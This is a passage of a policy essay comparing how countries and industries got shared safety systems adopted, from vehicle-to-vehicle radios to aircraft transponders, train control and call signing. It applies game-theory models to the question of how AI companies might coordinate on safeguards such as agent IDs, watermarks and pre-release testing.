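South Korea is the best case for the drift explanation. It began trials in 2014 and spent 50 billion won (roughly $40 million) on large demonstrations in 2019. Then the science ministry wanted LTE-based C-V2X while the transport ministry held to a DSRC-type radio, according to a report in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (정, 2026, *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*). After about two years of deadlock, the government settled on LTE. By then officials had cut the trials back sharply, and the main project never took place.

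The Korean dispute resembles the American one between the FCC and the Department of Transportation, but it stopped a different kind of investment, mostly the government's own programme. It shows that divided ministries can stall public spending, but it is weaker evidence that carmakers would have fitted radios if the ministries had agreed.

Later events also suggest that drift is an incomplete explanation. The decision for LTE came in 2023, but it had not brought a wide rollout three years later. 정, in *자율주행용 5G 주파수 찾는다* (2026), reports that only some pilot projects followed and that commercial use was delayed. Carmakers may not have considered the choice settled, however, because the government is already preparing to replace LTE with 5G, the next generation of mobile technology. The science ministry plans to publish a spectrum plan for 5G-based V2X by the end of 2026 and to begin the change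 in 2027. The LTE system uses 20 megahertz, and the 5G one will probably get 40.

One argument for the change is speed. An industry expert told 정 that LTE-based V2X has a delay of 60 to 65 milliseconds, much longer than an ordinary smartphone's. That delay hardly matters for a crash warning. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.3 metres in 65 milliseconds, and in the earlier blind-junction example the first message arrives several seconds before impact. Self-driving cars that share much more data may well need faster radio, but South Korea doesn't need it to start warning drivers.

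No country has fully commercialised the 5G version, according to the same report. If a government waits for it, as DSRC's critics would advise, another radio may be in development by the time the 5G one is ready.

### India's draft mandate

India may be the first country to try a mandate for all vehicles. A task force appointed by the road transport ministry recommended standards and frequencies in May 2025. TRAI, the telecoms regulator, reported in its *Consultation Paper on the Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication* (2026) that the telecommunications department then agreed in principle to make C-V2X the single national technology. The department would open 30 megahertz at first and reserve another 20 for later systems. On 10 June 2026, India exempted in-vehicle units using the first 30 megahertz from radio licensing, according to World Trade Scanner's *OBU for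 Communication Exempted from Radio Licence but Type Approval Remains*.

The mandate is a draft, which the ministry issued in July as notice G.S.R. 665(E). Simpliance's listing for companies that have to keep up with Indian regulations, *Draft Notification of the Central Motor Vehicles (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), labels it a draft. *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes it as a proposal for phased adoption, and NDTV's *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028* explains that the rules are not final.

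India's proposed V2V mandate has two stages, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026). From 1 October 2027, manufacturers that chose to fit V2V would have to follow a new Indian standard, AIS-230. From 1 October 2028, every newly made two-wheeler, passenger vehicle and commercial vehicle would need V2V. Earlier estimates put the cost at 5,000 to 7,000 rupees per vehicle, well under $100 and far below NHTSA's estimate for American cars.

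The draft combines a chosen radio, reserved spectrum and a date for mandatory installation. The United States never had all three at once. Within about fourteen months of the task force's report, India's road and telecoms authorities supported the same plan, while their American counterparts spent years opposing each other. If the waiting explanation is right, the United States should have done something close to this.

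But the C-V2X industry group 5GAA (2026) told the ministry on 26 August that AIS-230, the standard vehicles would have to meet, was still under development. Twenty-five months remained before the compulsory date, and manufacturers would need the finished standard before they could design, test and certify their products. The group supported keeping October 2028 as a first milestone. It suggested separate dates for newly approved models and for all newly made vehicles, and perhaps for different classes of vehicle. It also wanted time to prepare the system that issues security certificates.

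The mandate's benefit could depend on whether it covers two-wheelers, which are very common in India. 5GAA thought they might need special treatment in the standard, which seems fair, since a scooter has less room for electronics than a car and no dashboard speakers. But if two-wheelers made up three-quarters of the vehicles on the road and the government exempted them, only one encounter in sixteen would involve two equipped vehicles, even if all the remaining vehicles had radios.

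India would also take on the risk that critics saw in the American proposal. 5GAA endorses LTE-based C-V2X as the starting point, which South Korea plans to start replacing in 2027. India could use the 20 megahertz in reserve for a later radio, but vehicles with only the LTE version would then depend on India keeping the older warnings running alongside the new ones.

The voluntary year before October 2028 won't clearly show what carmakers do without compulsion, because any firm that fits radios that year will expect the law to make its rivals follow, as General Motors may have in 2014. The more useful results will come in the 2030s. At the 6 per cent replacement rate in the earlier American example, a mandate that began on time would bring the share of vehicles with radios to 30 per cent in about 2033.

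### How far the cases can be compared

Voluntary adoption has been low with a new radio in China, an older one in Europe and a purely national one in Japan, so it is hard to blame DSRC's failure mainly on the choice of radio. The waiting problem is the most likely common cause, but weak demand would also keep adoption low, and comparing these countries can't separate the two causes while no country has a mandate in force. The comparison is also little help in judging how much improvements in on-board sensors reduced demand, because carmakers in all of these countries could buy the same cameras and radar.

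The countries' outcomes also aren't independent of each other, because Volkswagen and Toyota sell cars in most of them and would rather not design a different radio for each. American indecision may therefore have held back investment even where local rules were stable. A large mandate in India or China could have the opposite effect by making radios cheaper everywhere, and American carmakers might then start fitting C-V2X for reasons that have little to do with American policy.

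The uptake figures measure different things. China's is a share of new cars, Japan's is one company's total from 2018, and the American figures describe individual projects. China's figure also doesn't measure how many drivers heed the warnings or how many crashes they avoid.

| Country or region | Choice of radio | Legal force | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | C-V2X, replacing DSRC | No duty to fit it; national plan with goals | Public projects and trials, including one with about 400 vehicles |
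| China | C-V2X | Recommended standards; draft duty for new commercial vehicles | 4.03% of new cars (344,000) in the first half of 2026; more than 11,000 roadside units |
| India | C-V2X | Draft duty for all new vehicles from October 2028 | Voluntary stage due to begin in October 2027 |
| European Union | Technology-neutral; Wi-Fi-based radio in Volkswagens, with carmakers planning C-V2X | No duty; member states rejected a common specification in 2019 | Standard equipment on the Volkswagen Golf from its 2019 redesign |
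| Japan | National 760 MHz system; C-V2X standards in preparation | No duty | More than 100,000 Toyota and Lexus cars by 2018 |
| South Korea | LTE-based C-V2X since 2023; 5G version planned | Government choice of radio, with no duty to fit it | Pilot projects |

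## Other safety systems that needed everyone to take part

No country has yet put a vehicle radio mandate into force, so the closest evidence on whether such mandates work comes from other industries. American law has required aircraft to broadcast their positions, railways to install automatic braking, and phone companies to sign their customers' calls. But websites were free to ignore the browser signal Do Not Track. In each case it matters who paid, who gained first, who had authority over the system, and whether the deadline moved.

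### Aircraft that broadcast their positions

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) does for aircraft roughly what NHTSA wanted V2V to do for cars. An onboard unit gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it about once a second to air traffic controllers and any nearby aircraft with a receiver. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, announced that aircraft would need the transmitter, called ADS-B Out, to fly in most controlled airspace from 1 January 2020. The receiver, ADS-B In, stayed optional.

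Owners paid for the equipment, typically a few thousand dollars for a light aircraft. The FAA benefited first, because its ground stations could track each equipped aircraft even when few others had the equipment. Pilots who bought receivers also benefited early, since the stations sent them free weather reports and the positions of other aircraft that radar had detected. By 2018, about 40,000 aircraft had the transmitter and more than 30,000 had the optional receiver (AirInsight, 2018).

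The ground stations also solved a compatibility problem. The FAA let light aircraft use a different radio frequency from airliners, and units on different frequencies can't receive each other's messages directly. Where a ground station is in range, it repeats messages sent on one frequency on the other. Cars with DSRC would have needed a similar translator at every junction to exchange messages with cars with C-V2X.

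Even with ten years' notice, most owners waited to install ADS-B equipment. According to General Aviation News' *Half of U.S. aircraft fleet will miss ADS-B deadline* (2018), 30.3 per cent of American aeroplanes had it in November 2018, including about half of business jets but only 17.5 per cent of piston aircraft. The same article cited a forecast that 46.2 per cent would be ready on time. Waiting made sense for an owner who thought that prices might fall or that the FAA might relent. The FAA tried to rule out relenting in *No Kidding*, a notice to pilots issued 21 months before the deadline.

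Aviation Today (2019) reported in April 2019 that 56,248 private and business aeroplanes had transmitters and that owners were adding just over 1,400 a month. At that pace the total would have reached about 69,000 by the deadline, well short of the 100,000 to 160,000 aircraft that the FAA thought might need them. Close to the deadline, the magazine Plane & Pilot put the number at over 100,000. If the two counts are comparable, owners sped up to nearly 5,000 a month once they believed the date would hold. Many were still late, as the business aviation association NBAA (2020) reported in June that the FAA had identified another 21,175 equipped aircraft since January.

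Plane & Pilot reported that 88 per cent of business aircraft had a transmitter, but only about 40 per cent of light aircraft did. However, aircraft that stay in uncontrolled airspace don't need one, and neither do gliders and balloons without electrical systems. Among active light aircraft that used the airspace covered by the rule, the magazine said the share might be as high as 70 per cent.

The FAA also offered owners of light aircraft a $500 rebate. Owners made 20,000 reservations across two rounds, according to an FAA briefing. If every reservation led to a payment, the rebates cost $10 million, which is tiny for a national safety system. They went to at most a fifth of the aircraft equipped by the deadline, and the late rush suggests that the deadline mattered more than the rebate. The FAA and the industry also spent six years removing practical obstacles through a joint working group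 called Equip 2020, according to the pilots' association EAA (2019).

### Trains that stop themselves

In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded within weeks with a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The system compares a train's position and speed with the limits ahead, and brakes if the driver doesn't. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, it must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches set the wrong way.

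The law was technology-neutral, unlike NHTSA's V2V proposal. It listed the accidents to prevent and required different railways' systems to work together, but left the design to the railways. The big freight companies agreed on a common design. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, kept its own system on its busy north-eastern lines, so freight locomotives that used those lines had to work with it.

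The railways paid most of the cost, though commuter lines received some public grants. The largest freight companies alone spent more than $10 billion, according to their trade association. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote its rules in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. That ratio makes the mandate a doubtful model for others, even though the railways finished the system.

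The waiting problem was also much milder than with V2V. A railway that equipped its own track and locomotives was immediately protected from its own drivers' mistakes, whatever other railways did. The difficulty came where companies shared track. American trains often run as "tenants" on a line owned by another company, the "host". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained that a tenant's train can cross the host's track safely only if the two companies' systems interoperate.

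Few railways were ready by 2015. One cause was a conflict between agencies, similar to the fight over the 5.9 GHz band. In 2013, the FCC stopped work on thousands of railway radio masts until it could review their effect on historic and tribal sites. Several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals rather than break the law. Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, and gave railways that had made enough progress by then until the end of 2020.

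Most railways needed the extra time. Another GAO review found that in March 2019 only four had finished and eleven were still testing in the field, and that "significant work" remained on making the systems interoperate. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the technology was running on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. The railways reported that host and tenant systems were also interoperable. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* gives the number of railways as 41. The project took twelve years, five of them after the original deadline.

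### Phone calls with a signature

Scammers often make a call appear to come from a local number or a bank. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets phone companies detect this. The caller's company attaches a digital signature to the call, with a grade for how much it can vouch for. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows neither. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

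The phone companies pay for this, and much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. A company that signs its calls protects the people who receive them, but only if those people's phone companies check the signatures. The same network externality held back V2V. Congress dealt with it in 2019 by ordering the FCC to require signing by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave some small companies until June 2023. An industry body, STI-GA (2026), sets the policy for who may sign calls, and the FCC oversees it.

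The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) explains that a call's signature is lost if any part of the route runs over older equipment that doesn't use internet protocol. If a call passes through three links, each with an 80 per cent chance of being modern, the signature has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Congress gave the older networks an open-ended extension until a workable alternative was available, so a company could avoid the cost of signing by keeping old equipment.

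TransNexus, a firm that sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that arrive at its customers' networks with a signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, quotes the firm's finding that this share fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspected that some companies were deliberately sending calls over old equipment to "launder their identity".

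The share has risen since. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) put it at 42.3 per cent, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) put it at a record 54.8 per cent. The August figure may be somewhat too high, because the firm's figures for A, B and C signatures add up to only 47.5 per cent.

Companies vary widely around this average. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that about 85 per cent of calls between the seven largest carriers carried signatures, compared with around 20 per cent for smaller companies. News 12 reported figures from a consumer group, U.S. PIRG Education Fund, on the 9,242 phone companies on file with the FCC in September 2025. Of these, 4,084 had fully adopted the required technology and nearly 3,000 had not adopted it at all. U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025) said the number with full protection had fallen in a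 year. Some companies without full protection were still within the law, because they ran old networks or resold service on another company's network.

The FCC has a strong sanction, which is to remove a phone company from its database. Phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there, so a company that is removed loses its business. The Congressional Research Service (2026) includes such removals among the FCC's recent measures against automated calls, or robocalls. But the FCC can't punish a company for using an exemption. In 2025 it proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In May 2026 it proposed to ban companies from deliberately routing calls over old equipment and to make them block most unsigned calls that reach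 them over modern links. It asked whether blocking might drive dishonest companies to abandon modern links.

Signing has had no obvious effect on the number of unwanted calls. Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, and the yearly total had stayed between 50 and 55 billion for five years, Telecompetitor reported. ConsumerAffairs (2026) gave a lower total of 48.7 billion for the twelve months to July 2026. These figures include useful calls such as payment reminders. Scam and telemarketing calls alone averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion a month from January to September 2025, according to the consumer group's analysis, reported by CBS News. In July 2026 there were 2.13 billion, about the same as the monthly average in 2024.

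Complaint figures are slightly more encouraging. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) notes that complaints about illegal robocalls remain well below their 2017 peak, although total complaints to the registry rose in 2025. But the peak came four years before call signing became compulsory, so other measures may explain much of the fall. Still, there might have been more scam calls without signatures.

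A signature does give the recipient's company some evidence of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6 per cent of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8 per cent of C-grade ones. Yet the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. A dishonest sender can have a valid signature, just as one could have had a valid certificate under the system NHTSA planned for cars.

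### A browser signal that sites could ignore

Do Not Track was a web browser setting that sent every site a request not to track the user across the internet. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the main browsers soon added it at almost no cost. Obeying it could be expensive for sites, because many made money by letting advertisers track their visitors. The Federal Trade Commission supported the idea, but no law required sites to comply.

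In February 2012 the main American online advertising alliance promised at a White House event to honour Do Not Track, a browser signal asking sites not to track the user. That summer Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default didn't express anyone's choice, and said they would not honour it. They also disagreed with privacy groups about what "tracking" meant. Some of those groups wanted sites to stop collecting data, while advertisers would only agree to stop using it to choose adverts. The alliance left the standards talks in 2013, and the group running them closed in 2019 without a finished standard. Apple removed the setting from its browser that year because sites could use it as one more detail to tell users apart.

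Do Not Track failed for a different reason than V2V did. Millions of browsers were already sending the signal, and a site that obeyed it protected its own visitors immediately, whether or not any other site did. But the firms that had to act would lose money by obeying, and nothing happened to them if they refused.

Its successor, Global Privacy Control, appeared in 2020 and is technically almost the same, but about a dozen states now have laws backing it. California residents have a right to stop companies from selling their personal data, and companies must treat the signal as a request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about ignoring the signal. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 over several privacy failings, including this one.

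Compliance is still patchy enough that California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint search for offenders in September 2025. Users also have to find a browser or add-on that sends the signal, and Google's Chrome, the most popular browser, had no built-in setting for it. From January 2027 California will require browsers to offer one. Comparing the two signals is close to a natural experiment, because the legal duty changed while the technology barely did. But attitudes to privacy also hardened between 2012 and 2020, so the law may not fully explain the difference in results.

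| System | Who paid | Who gained first | Who had authority | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Aircraft owners, with some $500 rebates | Air traffic control and pilots with receivers | FAA | January 2020, unchanged | 88% of business aircraft and perhaps 70% of the light aircraft that needed it, near the deadline |
| Positive train control | Railways, with some public grants | Each railway, on its own track | Congress and the Federal Railroad Administration | 2015, moved to 2018 and then 2020 | All 57,536 required miles |
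| STIR/SHAKEN | Phone companies | Customers of companies that check signatures | FCC, with an industry body | June 2021, later for small companies and open-ended for old networks | About half of calls arrive signed |
| Do Not Track | Sites and advertisers, if they obeyed | Visitors to sites that obeyed | Nobody | None | Widely ignored |
| Global Privacy Control | Sites and advertisers | Residents of states with a law | State regulators | Varies by state | Legal duty, with patchy compliance |

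### Lessons from another set of industries

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in four other cases: a European project on how to identify nanomaterials, a European law on sharing environmental data, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the internet. They recommend rules that can adapt to new technology, early agreement on definitions and measurements, ways to verify compliance instead of relying on goodwill, and collaboration between engineers and regulators.

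The advice on verification fits the American cases best. Faults in an ADS-B transmitter show up in its signal, and in April 2019 the FAA could identify 4,006 aircraft whose new equipment didn't fully meet the rules. The Federal Railroad Administration certified each host railway's system. But someone who switched on Do Not Track had no practical way to tell whether a site had complied.

Early agreement on definitions would also have helped Do Not Track, which never had a settled meaning. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that joining up incompatible systems takes "considerably more effort" once they are entrenched. Phone companies found this when they had to add signatures to a network that was decades old in places.

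The case for adaptable rules is weaker. Aircraft owners bought transmitters in large numbers once they were convinced that the FAA would not change the deadline. The FCC revised its call-signing rules repeatedly but kept the exemption for old networks each time. Faveri and colleagues' main example is the European data law, whose 2007 formats suited neither live sensors nor machine learning. That is a good reason to let technical details change, but not to make deadlines flexible too. The law still made more than 95 per cent of the datasets accessible by 2023, though their quality was uneven and some countries ran a second system for their own use.

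Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent two years in the same talks on Do Not Track, so collaboration alone was not enough. None of the four recommendations directly addresses who pays or who can punish a firm that refuses, which is the main difference between Do Not Track and its successor.

### What the successes had in common

For both ADS-B and positive train control, a regulator could keep out anyone who didn't comply. An aircraft without a transmitter could not routinely enter busy airspace, and a railway without train control could not legally keep running the trains the law covered. Early adopters of both systems also had something to connect to from the start, either a government ground station or their own track, while the first buyers of V2V cars did not.

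Keeping a requirement in place seems to matter more than holding to its original deadline. Congress postponed the railways' deadline by five years but never dropped the requirement, and the railways kept spending. NHTSA never made its V2V proposal a requirement. The FAA also had the advantage that its rule covered existing aircraft, whereas NHTSA did not propose to cover vehicles already on the road. The aircraft fleet could change over by a single date, without waiting for owners to replace old aircraft.

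These four cases can't prove a general rule. Only two clearly succeeded, too few to show which of their shared features mattered. Both successes involved professional or licensed operators who already answered to a specialist safety regulator, and that may have mattered more than anything in the table. All four cases are also American, and well known because they either finished or failed publicly. A fairer test would start with every interoperability mandate that governments proposed over some period, including those they quietly dropped, and count how many produced a working system.

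## Which AI safeguards depend on other firms adopting them

The comparison with DSRC fits safeguards such as labels on an AI company's shopping agents, which are meant to show websites who is responsible for the agents but achieve little until websites read them. It hardly applies to training a chatbot not to give dangerous medical advice, because that makes the company's own customers safer immediately, whatever its rivals do.

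*Shared formats* are the safeguards most like DSRC, because they work only if other organisations use them too. They include marks showing that AI made a picture, identifiers for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel), and common forms for reporting accidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is exploring how to identify agents and limit what they may do. Its frameworks often influence buyers and regulators but aren't binding, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

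*Costly precautions* work even if no other company adopts them, but they put the company that takes them at a disadvantage. The main examples are longer testing and slower release. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, give others, such as limiting a self-driving car's speed or turning down revenue from a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. They argue that careful development may never pay for itself through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

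*Self-contained safeguards*, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, protect the adopter's own users immediately. Chan and colleagues say the same of tools for stepping in when an agent malfunctions or for undoing its actions. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to provide these safeguards, though Askell and colleagues warn that customers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

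Some safeguards, such as refusals, belong to more than one group. Refusing to give a distressed user dangerous advice protects that user, but refusing to help a scammer protects only the scammer's potential victims. If ten models can write equally good scam emails and nine refuse, the scammer can use the tenth. Against this kind of misuse, refusals depend on other firms even more than V2V did, because V2V would still have worked in most encounters if one car in ten had lacked a radio.

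Incident reporting is also a mixed case. A common vocabulary is a shared format, but an honest report can embarrass the company that files it, while its rivals get many of the lessons.

### When agreement is enough

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a common format for agent IDs. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
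| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **A does not adopt** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A should adopt if it expects B to adopt, because 3 is better than 0, and stay out if it expects B to stay out, because 0 is better than −1. Both outcomes are stable, since neither firm gains by switching alone. If A puts the chance of B adopting at *p*, adopting is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 25 per cent. A therefore needs only modest assurance that B will adopt.

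When a safeguard works for each company only if the other adopts it too, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. A published standard lets each company see what the other will build, and the meetings to write it give both a chance to commit. Farrell and Saloner found that talking first can break this kind of stalemate.

Agreement is harder when each company wants its own format to win. Suppose A gets 4 if both use its format and 2 if both use B's, while B's payoffs are the reverse. Both would gain from agreeing on either format, but each has a reason to hold out for its own. Barrett's *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* finds that redesign costs and network effects also weaken firms' incentive to adopt an international standard where a different technology already has a market. If A already had a working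 format and switching cost it 4, a common format worth 3 would leave it worse off. Agreeing early avoids that cost but increases the risk of picking the wrong format.

### When agreement is not enough

Now suppose the two companies are deciding whether to spend several more months testing their models before release.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A skips testing** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

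Skipping is better for A whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B tests, and 0 instead of −1 if B skips, so A would skip even if it were certain that B would test. B is in the same position, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both skip and get 0, although each would get 2 if both tested.

A shared testing standard would settle which tests to run, but it wouldn't change this result. A company that ignored the standard would keep its head start, whereas one that ignores a common ID format loses the benefit of the format. The standard might save each company the work of designing its own tests, but in this example the saving would have to be more than 1 to make testing the better choice.

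A penalty of more than 1 for skipping would also work. With a penalty of 1.5, A would get 1.5 from skipping if B tested and −1.5 if B skipped, so A would do better by testing in either case. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 2. Inspectors would also need a clear definition of adequate testing, which a standard can provide.

The same penalty would get both companies to adopt the ID format. More generally, Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, but only some solutions to a stag hunt also solve a prisoner's dilemma.

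Companies might welcome such a penalty, since enforcement moves both of them from 0 to 2 in the table. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, so a mandate might raise the leading firms' profits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related argument that a company can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if it wants to.

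Outside enforcement can also disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 American order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government but lapsed after a change of administration. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no global authority can enforce limits on AI and that developers can train models covertly.

### Whether fear of disaster could replace enforcement

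The testing table covers a single decision, but AI companies release models repeatedly. Suppose they face the same choice every year, each values next year's profit at 80 per cent of this year's, and each will stop testing for good if it catches the other skipping. Testing forever is worth 10 to each company. Skipping is worth 3 if the rival notices within a year, 8.9 if it takes four years, and 10.1 if it takes five. The companies can therefore keep each other testing if skipping is detected within four years.

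*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a possible disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. When the risk is low, the firms race and can't sustain an agreement to slow down. When the risk is high, holding back is stable and an all-out race isn't. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, so the problem resembles choosing a common format, where each firm will cooperate if it expects the other to.

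The middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is how strongly a firm's profits rise with its own capability, *β* is how strongly they fall with its rival's, and *g* is the pace of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is ½, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1. If *g* rose to ¾, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.5, and firms would be willing to hold back at lower levels of risk. But in the middle range, holding back can fail if firms keep new models secret for too long, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

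The model gives good reason not to assume that the testing table always holds. But it assumes that both firms know how great the danger is, and real companies disagree about that. A company that thinks the risk is low will race even if its rival would prefer to slow down. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes work by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who found that groups trying to avoid a catastrophe were unlikely to cooperate when they didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. AI companies face a similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how much testing would prevent a disaster.

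Other researchers also disagree about which game fits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race in which an unsafe choice earns a company 1.4 more per round whatever its rival does, and the harm comes only later, as accumulated risk. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) class races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. They also used a language model to sort 1,612 AI risks from a public database. It classified 604 as involving several actors whose choices affected each other, and matched each of those to an average of three out of six simple games. A safe practice may well be a stag hunt if it takes a week, but it looks more like a prisoner's dilemma if it delays a release by six months.

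### How AI differs from cars

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, while the emergency braking agreement needed twenty carmakers. Suppose a format is worth adopting only if everyone joins, and each company is 90 per cent likely to do so. With five companies, the chance that the other four all join is 66 per cent, well above the 25 per cent needed in the format example. With twenty, the chance that the other nineteen all join is 14 per cent, which is too low for any company to start. A format is easier to agree on when there are few developers, though agent IDs would still need thousands of websites to read them.

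Companies can more easily check whether their competitors are taking costly precautions when there are only a few of them. But Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are nearly tied, because each has more to gain by cutting corners.

AI companies can also change their products much faster than carmakers can. Replacing a country's cars takes many years, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user in a day. Early adopters can therefore avoid much of the long wait that Farrell and Saloner described, and a bad format is easier to replace. But a company can drop a safeguard as quickly as it added it, whereas a carmaker can't easily remove the radios from cars it has sold.

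This makes promises about costly precautions less reliable. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Such a clause limits how much a company can lose by being the only careful one (the −1 in the testing table). It also means that one careless company could cause others to lower their safeguards.

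Freely downloadable models have no close equivalent among cars. A developer can't update or recall the copies that people already have, and users can alter them to remove refusals or marks. This most weakens safeguards that fail if even one model lacks them, such as refusing to help scammers. It also makes testing rules harder to enforce, because a regulator can fine the publisher but can't undo the release.

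Agent IDs would be less affected by this, because a bank could refuse any agent without a valid ID, whichever model it ran on, much as the FAA keeps aircraft without transmitters out of busy airspace. Downloadable software might even help an ID format spread, if the publisher built in support for it and most users left it on.

Finally, some people want AI safeguards to fail. Nearly every driver wants crash warnings to work, but someone who makes a fake picture to deceive people wants it to have no mark. Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself. Adoption figures can therefore exaggerate the protection. If 90 per cent of AI pictures kept their marks but only 20 per cent of the deceptive ones did, software that looked for marks would miss 80 per cent of the deceptive pictures. Attackers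 also force designers to keep changing a format, which makes it harder for everyone else to stay compatible.

### What technical standards can add

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued for AI safety standards in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. "TAI" means transformative AI, systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. O'Keefe and colleagues propose identifying the best safety measures and then making sure that leading developers adopt them, for example by law. Because such laws often refer to standards from private bodies, they want people who worry about advanced AI to help write those standards.

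They argue that private bodies can update standards faster than governments can update regulations, and that a precise standard is cheaper to follow than a vague ideal. American law also gives standard-setting some protection from antitrust suits, so rivals can work together on standards with less legal risk. They admit that industry employees could dominate the process, that it is often slow, and that it favours uniformity over experiment.

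O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish safety standards, their main subject, from interoperability standards. The testing example supports their plan on this point, because a safety standard that slows down the companies following it needs a law or some other penalty behind it. They think voluntary standards would still help by giving the public a minimum to judge companies against. That would work to the extent that a bad reputation hurts a company more than skipping tests helps it.

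One critic in the comments, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, thought that standards spread good practice to the companies behind the leaders but seldom influence the leaders themselves. Another feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible win the race. This is the −1 for testing alone, a serious objection to voluntary standards but a weaker one to a rule that binds everybody. A third warned against hastily standardising a losing design, as governments had done with computer networks. Krier asked what an AI version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like. Volkswagen had programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test, so a mandatory standard also needs tests that companies can't easily game.

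A website that ignored HTTP, the shared protocol that browsers and websites use, would have had no visitors. A defender of standards cited HTTP's success, but that success is little evidence of whether companies would follow a standard for costly testing. The same commenter's other example, encryption, is better because widely used encryption standards withstand constant attack. But both people in an encrypted conversation want it to stay private, while someone who makes a fake picture has the file and can keep trying to remove its mark.

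Starting with the formats companies mind least and working up to harder ones could reduce their resistance. Companies might readily agree on a standard way to tell customers which model had answered a request. They would probably resist adding whether they train new models on customers' data, because the answer could lose them business. Agreeing on the easy part would create a working group and a habit of cooperation, but companies would still risk losing business over the harder disclosure, so a law would probably still have to require it.

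Mengesha writes about what happens after safeguards fail. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing disasters, and much less into planning a joint response. Mengesha attributes this to a few organisations bearing the costs of work that benefits many. Suppose an emergency plan costs one developer 10 and is worth 1 to each of twenty organisations, including the developer. The plan is worth twice its cost overall, but the developer gets back only a tenth of what it spends.

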